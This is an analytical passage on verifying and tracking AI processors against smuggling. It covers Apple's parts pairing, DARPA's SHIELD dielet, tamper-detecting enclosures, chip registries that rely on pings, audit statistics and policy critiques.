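Apple has used pairing on a very large scale. In 2016, some iPhones stopped working after a software update and displayed "Error 53", often because a repairer had replaced the fingerprint sensor. Apple apologised and released a fix. In 2018, an Australian court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for telling at least 275 customers that they were no longer entitled to a remedy because a third party had repaired their device.

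Apple later relied more on warnings. From December 2021, the settings on many iPhones showed whether a replacement battery, screen or camera was a genuine Apple part or an unknown one. Apple said the message did not stop people from using the phone, but some replacements still disabled individual features.

In April 2024, Apple announced that some iPhone models would accept used genuine parts and that it would extend its anti-theft lock to parts. If a phone detected a part from another phone whose owner had locked it or reported it lost, it would restrict the part's calibration. This is close to what a chip registry would need, because a theft report on one device would also apply to parts harvested from it. But it works partly because phones regularly contact Apple's servers, and an AI processor doesn't have to contact any server.

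A federal jury in Washington convicted Haotian Sun and Pengfei Xue of mail fraud and conspiracy in February 2024. According to the US Justice Department, they and others submitted more than 5,000 counterfeit iPhones to Apple between 2017 and 2019, hoping to receive genuine replacements. The phones had spoofed serial numbers or IMEI numbers, which identify a phone to mobile networks.

The fraud shows that a manufacturer can accept a false identity even when it has the device. A company that exchanges faulty AI modules could reduce this risk by checking the processor's signature as well as the serial number before sending a replacement. The fraud took place before Apple introduced its parts history, so it doesn't show how well that feature works.

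### SHIELD's tiny chip

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build a tamper-evident identity into the chip's package through its SHIELD programme. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) set out the goal of making a "dielet", a 100-by-100-micrometre chip with an encryption engine and tamper sensors. The dielet was to cost less than a penny and expose recycled parts, false markings, factory rejects, unauthorised production and clones.

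To check a part, an inspector holds a reader close to it. The reader powers the dielet by radio and sends the dielet's serial number to a server, which sends back a challenge. The dielet returns an encrypted answer along with its sensor data. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a design with unpowered sensors that can record attempts to desolder or open the package. The dielet is also meant to break if anyone tries to remove it. *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, by Freifeld and Chaparala, describes work at Draper, an engineering company, on making such parts electrically robust but physically fragile.

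A dielet in an H100's package would move with the processor and could record the desoldering, but nobody would know until somebody scanned it. Because the dielet has no electrical connection to the processor, the processor would keep working, and the dielet would prove only its own identity. It can therefore be linked to the processor only while it stays in its original package. Mounting a package on its first board also heats it, so the server would need a record of the sensor readings after lawful assembly to distinguish that heat from later desoldering.

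The research institute SRI International built a working prototype. In *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, Kane, Braun and colleagues report embedding a dielet in the package of a Xilinx chip and checking it in one to two seconds, including the exchange with the server. This result shows that the identification works, but it doesn't give an error rate for detecting desoldering.

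In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, DARPA programme manager Serge Leef said the dielet cost less than a penny, while existing security devices started at 25 cents. SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which generally means a prototype that works in a realistic setting. A large defence contractor was considering it, and DARPA was still looking for partners to put it into use.

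DARPA lists the programme as complete and names no manufacturer that adopted the dielet. The dielet's price was probably not the main obstacle. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes a supply model in which chipmakers would ship their products to a separate facility, which would install the dielets and send the products on. Like DNA marking, this would add a step to the supply chain, and somebody would have to run the servers and scan the parts.

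### Enclosures that detect a breach

Some security devices, such as the modules that protect banks' cryptographic keys, have an enclosure lined with a mesh of fine conductors. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh and erases the keys if somebody breaks through it.

Other enclosures need no battery while the device is off. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh whose electrodes differ slightly because of manufacturing variation. The device measures their capacitance (their ability to store charge) and uses it to rebuild a key that unlocks its other secrets. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements and destroys the key. As with memory PUFs, error correction has to allow for changes in the environment.

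*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) discusses wrapping a whole circuit board in foil or covering it above and below. A processor removed from this enclosure could no longer unlock its secrets. Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues instead put randomly scattered glitter in a resin coating. A camera inside the coating photographs the pattern, and software turns the picture into an identifier.

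Radio can protect something as large as a server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, placed antennas inside a metal case and recorded how radio waves travelled between them. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the signal. In simplified form, each reading consists of:

reading = original reading + normal drift + effect of tampering + noise

The system raises an alarm when the reading differs from the original by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold detects smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms, because temperature changes and moving fans also affect the signal.

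Over ten days in a running server, the system reliably detected a needle 1 millimetre thick inserted 40 millimetres into the case. Removing a GPU module is a much larger change and should be easier to detect. False alarms are the harder problem. By the same rule of thumb as for GPU fingerprints, even ten days without a false alarm would be consistent with one every three or four days.

Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a radio system for detecting tampering by inserting a needle at 250 points in a desktop computer. They set the alarm threshold so that none of the undisturbed readings triggered it. The system detected every insertion when it used a 7-gigahertz range of frequencies, but missed 77% with a single 20-megahertz band. Because the 7-gigahertz range may conflict with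 radio regulations, they added a panel of 64 adjustable reflectors, which improved detection in narrow bands and reduced interference from fans.

### Enclosing AI processors

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting AI processors in secure enclosures with a second processor that checks how they are used. An enclosure could hold one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if inspectors can visit and only need to know whether somebody has interfered with the hardware. If the rules must hold after the owner stops cooperating, the enclosure must also disable the processor when somebody breaks in.

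*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two levels of response to tampering. The first would erase the secrets inside, including the private key that the chip uses to sign claims. The second, which is optional, would also blow many microscopic fuses and make the chip permanently unusable.

The milder response, erasing the key but leaving the chip working, could make tracking worse. An H100 without its key could not prove its identity to a registry, so inspectors who found it would need a die identifier or a fingerprint to match it with its records. Erasing the key makes sense if the aim is to prevent false claims, but a chip that kept its key and permanently recorded the breach might be more useful to a registry.

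Someone also has to learn of a breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each processor could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal would prompt an investigation.

There is little evidence on how well any of this would work for AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an enclosure would have to let that heat out without giving an intruder a way in. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. They think a well-resourced state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

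### Measuring the board itself

An assembled board's impedance, which is how strongly it opposes an alternating current, depends on its components, solder and copper tracks. A tester can measure impedance at many frequencies and compare the results with an earlier record. Replacing a component may change the results. An inspector could take the measurements with laboratory equipment, or the manufacturer could build sensors into the product so that its software can log a change, report it or shut the device down.

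To detect a transplant, the registry needs to link its record to the processor as well as the board. If it holds only the old board's pattern, a new board will just be unrecognized. A sensor on the processor die could solve this by checking whether the circuit around it has changed.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that too few measurements exist to judge such methods. Researchers usually report whether a method detected a few chosen changes, which differ between studies. Researchers also know little about how much readings vary between normal boards or in different environments. Harrison and colleagues expect that detecting a processor's move to another board will need different sensing from detecting a probe on a wire. Good results at detecting probes therefore wouldn't establish an error rate for detecting transplants.

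### What honest owners would pay

False alarms become expensive when the response is permanent. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 processors, each in an enclosure that gives one false alarm every ten years on average. That is about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a processor worth $22,500, the annual loss would be $22.5 million. If each alarm only led to an inspection, the data centre would need nearly three inspections a day.

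Repairs create a similar problem. If 5% of processors (an invented figure) need physical attention each year and failures are independent, an enclosure with eight processors has a 34% chance of needing to be opened within a year, and one with 72 has a 98% chance. Because large enclosures are more likely to need opening, Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare processors in those that must stay closed. Staat and colleagues say that their radio system, unlike conductive meshes, can take a new reference reading after authorised work.

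Pairing can also stop people from reusing good parts. If only NVIDIA could approve a new combination of processor and board, an independent repairer could not use a working board from a scrapped server without NVIDIA's permission. This would obstruct a lawful repairer in Texas as well as the Shenzhen repair shops. Customers might worry that a government could order NVIDIA to withhold approval.

In 2024, Oregon became the first US state to ban pairing that prevents a working replacement part from functioning in newer consumer electronics. The law also restricts misleading warnings about replacement parts. Harrison and colleagues object that right-to-repair laws prevent phone makers from protecting customers against malicious parts. A ban on blocking does weaken that protection, but an accurate warning can still tell the owner that a part has changed. Oregon's law doesn't cover data-centre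 hardware, though a similar compromise could work there. The processor could keep running on its new board, and the repairer could report the new pairing to the registry, so lawful repairs would improve its records.

New designs would take years to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the necessary hardware to all leading AI processors would take one to four years, and that older processors would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the changeover would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also warns that new hardware takes years to make and even longer to replace the hardware already in use.

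No one can add a seal inside the package or a sensor on the die to a chip that has already been sold. Owners might be able to add an outer enclosure to a server that could show whether anyone later opened it. The enclosure would not show whether the processors inside had already come from other boards, and the new owner of a smuggled H100 would have no reason to install an enclosure.

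## What can tracking still show when a moved chip stops answering?

The transplanted H100 could still sign a challenge, but its new owner has no reason to let it. The registry can show only that the chip answered every day until, say, 3 March and hasn't answered since.

Processors stop answering for many reasons, most of them lawful:

| Reason | What the holder could show an inspector | What could stay uncertain |
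|---|---|---|
| Failure | The broken module | Whether it contains the registered processor |
| Repair | A repair record, then a new signed answer | Very little, once the processor answers again |
| Retirement | A recycler's record of destruction | Whether the record is honest |
| Isolated network | The processor running on site | What happens between visits |
| Storage or shipping | Boxes and delivery papers | What is in the boxes |
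| Diversion | Nothing, or a decoy | Where the processor went |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests using on-site audits to cover data centres with no outside connection. Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing checks also reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses. A regulator could partly make up for this by setting a deadline for a chip's first answer after delivery. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, thousands of servers would have missed such a deadline.

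Innocent causes would probably far outnumber diversions. Suppose a registry covers 100,000 GPUs, 5% of them stop answering each year because of faults and repairs, and smugglers divert another 200. Only 200 of the 5,200 missing GPUs, or about 4%, would have been diverted. (All these figures are invented.)

Investigators can learn more from a pattern of missing answers than from a single one. At the same 5% rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would lose about one a week. If 64 stopped answering on the same night, separate faults would be very unlikely to be the cause. A power cut or network failure could be, but the GPUs would normally be back within days. A single transplanted H100, however, would look just like one that had broken down.

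A registry of board serial numbers would also produce a false lead after every lawful transplant, because the old card would stop answering.

### From a missing answer to a lead

A useful registry entry would record who last held the processor, where it was, and when it last sent a signed, timestamped response. If the H100 responded from Johor on 3 March and missed its check on 4 March, investigators would know which day's camera footage, delivery records and staff rotas to ask for. With only an annual inventory, they might have to search a full year of records.

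The holder also needs a duty to explain what happened. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a verifier could presume that a party refusing to cooperate had broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. For ambiguous evidence, they suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, or partial penalties. A missing answer from one GPU would justify only a request for clarification. If the company then refused to let anyone see its servers, the refusal would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

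Imposing this duty on later owners would be harder. The research group Convergence Analysis, writing before the 2024 US election, found that registering chips at manufacture would require cooperation from only two or three American companies, because NVIDIA and AMD had over 95% of the market. But there was no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. The United States would have to expand the rule that extends its export controls to some foreign-made goods, and the group expected substantial objections from allies. Without such reports, the registry would not show who owned a chip after an ordinary resale.

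The Chip Security Act wouldn't force a missing processor to stop working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A regulator would therefore have to act on the chip's failure to respond while it kept working for its new owner.

### When officials cannot complete a check

After visiting a foreign buyer to check on goods, an American export officer rates the check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer didn't cooperate or nobody could establish what had happened to the goods.

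The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, which concerned Russia and Belarus, not AI chips. Officers rated 94 checks unverified and 38 unfavourable, so they failed to get an answer more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

Staff should have put the parties to all 94 unverified checks on a watch list for closer screening. They left 15 off and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. In another case, a company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended adding it to the Bureau's formal list of unverified companies, but nobody nominated it. Even among the 38 unfavourable checks, seven produced no investigative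 lead.

The Bureau blamed its heavy workload for the watch-list delays. A chip registry could add thousands of unanswered challenges a year to that workload, so it would need staff to follow up on them as well as servers to send the challenges.

### Adding up the records

Regulators can also look for missing processors by comparing how many a company bought with how many it can account for. Suppose it bought 1,000:

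| Status | Processors |
|---|---|
| Answered this month from the right place | 940 |
| In repair, according to the repairer | 25 |
| Destroyed, according to the recycler | 15 |
| On an isolated network, where an inspector saw them running | 8 |
| Unexplained | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The company now has to explain 12 processors. This check works best when the repair and recycling figures come from other businesses, because the company could falsify its own figures to make the totals match. The regulator must also count processors rather than cards, because an inventory of board serial numbers could list 12 empty cards in a storeroom as spares and leave nothing unexplained.

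Trade records can reveal a discrepancy even when no chip answers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). These figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods being rerouted on the way, but a gap this large is still a good reason to investigate the route, although it doesn't identify a company or a chip. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced other routes by examining university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

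### Hardware that nobody declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and checking that no large amount of computing is undeclared. A chip registry is one way to make the declarations. When the H100 leaves the cloud company without a record, it falls under the second task.

One proposal combines six layers of verification that could back each other up. One layer uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

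A power meter in the cloud company's data centre can't measure a processor that has left. For hidden computing clusters, the hardware layers could instead rely on checking the owners and locations of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, or on building chips or servers that block unapproved work, which would mostly help with future hardware. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in use would make the ownership and location checks difficult. They treat searches for hidden data centres as only a supplement, since owners can conceal a site or spread the work over many small ones.

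The layers that rely on people don't depend on the processor responding. Moving hundreds of processors would involve repairers, drivers and data-centre staff, any of whom might talk. In the Gatekeeper case, a tip led agents to the relabelling operation. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Their whole scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A laboratory with 30 transplanted H100s would be far below that scale, though it might still matter for export controls.

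They warn that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the method least likely to be detected. Checking registered GPUs more often would therefore add little if nobody looked for unregistered ones.

### CSET's assessment

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged location checks on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that it compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

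CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on which scenarios CSET chose, but it doesn't rest on a single guess about prices or smuggling rates. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

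CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. This could be the Bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It would help keep track of resold GPUs, which could otherwise drop out of the records when one company sells them to another. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first and, after a trial period, have the Bureau decide what to require.

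CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says the checks' "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Feldgoise says it is "unknowable" how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

None of CSET's four criteria specifically concerns a processor that has changed boards.

### How many checks are enough?

Inspections may be cheap enough to use more widely. Grunewald proposes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers hire private auditors, accredited by the Bureau, to make random visits. If auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit.

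That would be 840 visits a year. The Bureau makes about 1,500 checks a year on exports of every kind, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

A small number of visits can be enough only if most chips are in large data centres. For example, if a million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, 420 random visits in six months would have a 95% chance of including any particular site. If the same chips were spread over 1,400 sites, the chance would fall to 26%.

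An auditor who reaches the right site still has to notice that something is wrong. Grunewald suggests counting the servers and inspecting a few of them closely. The count would not reveal that the H100 had been removed if its old server were still in the rack, so the close inspection matters more.

Suppose a share p of the units at a site are decoys, including cards without processors, and one check recognises a decoy with probability d. A random check then finds a decoy with probability p × d. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them find at least one is:

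probability = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 5% of the units are decoys, the results are:

| Chance of recognising a decoy (d) | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

If each decoy carries the expected sticker, the last row applies to an inspector who reads only stickers. Reading all 1,000 stickers at a site would not help, because every number would match. The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly worked this way. Sticker checks can still reveal a missing card or an unexpected serial number. But starting up 60 randomly chosen GPUs and having each sign a new challenge would be far better at finding decoys, because neither a replica nor an empty card can sign.

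The table assumes that the inspector has a separate chance of recognising each decoy, but decoys from one source may be nearly identical. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector's method works on that kind of decoy at all, 60 checks will succeed only 48% of the time, and more checks can't raise this above 50%. Using two different methods would then help more than taking a larger sample.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare cases. If one GPU in 1,000 is missing, 60 checks have only a 6% chance of including a missing one. Pings can greatly narrow the search by showing which GPUs have stopped answering. If 20% of those are really gone, and each check has a 90% chance of detecting this, 15 checks among them will find at least one missing GPU about 95% of the time. Avellar likewise suggests starting with timing checks, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks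 wrong, though video is easier to stage or fake.

All these figures assume that the holder doesn't know which units the inspector will choose and can't prepare them. The Bureau normally notifies the foreign government or company before a visit.

### Deterrence and the burden on honest owners

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an imperfect check can still warn officials early and make smugglers more likely to be caught. Avellar considers a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, which tracking would do if it forced smugglers to transplant processors instead of just changing labels.

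But detection deters smugglers only if penalties follow. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that chip smuggling had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Hsu and Sun pleaded guilty after that, so the risk to smugglers has increased. Enforcement is still slow. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the Bureau had closed only seven of 290 cases concerning Russia and Belarus, and that a case generally takes four to five years.

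Critics doubt that tracking information would be worth collecting. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence programme weakens the feasibility argument, at least for owners who cooperate. The context argument still holds, because a prohibited customer can use a chip that is in a permitted country. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether they would damage trust in American technology.

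In the example with 100,000 GPUs, honest owners would have to explain 5,000 of the 5,200 missing answers each year. If each explanation took an hour, the work would occupy about three full-time employees, a small cost for hardware worth more than $2 billion. The more serious burden would be disclosing where their computers are and risking an investigation whenever a GPU broke.

Tracking can't follow a chip whose new owner never lets it answer, so the claim that determined smugglers would escape is partly right. But NVIDIA's chips normally enter the market through a lawful sale, so the seller would know who first held a smuggled one. A large cloud company that wants to buy more chips would have a strong reason to account for the missing H100, while a shell company with a rented address could disappear, as the buyer in Hong Kong seems to have done. Sellers could limit how many chips they lose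 to such customers by shipping in small batches and waiting for each batch to answer from the declared site before sending the next.
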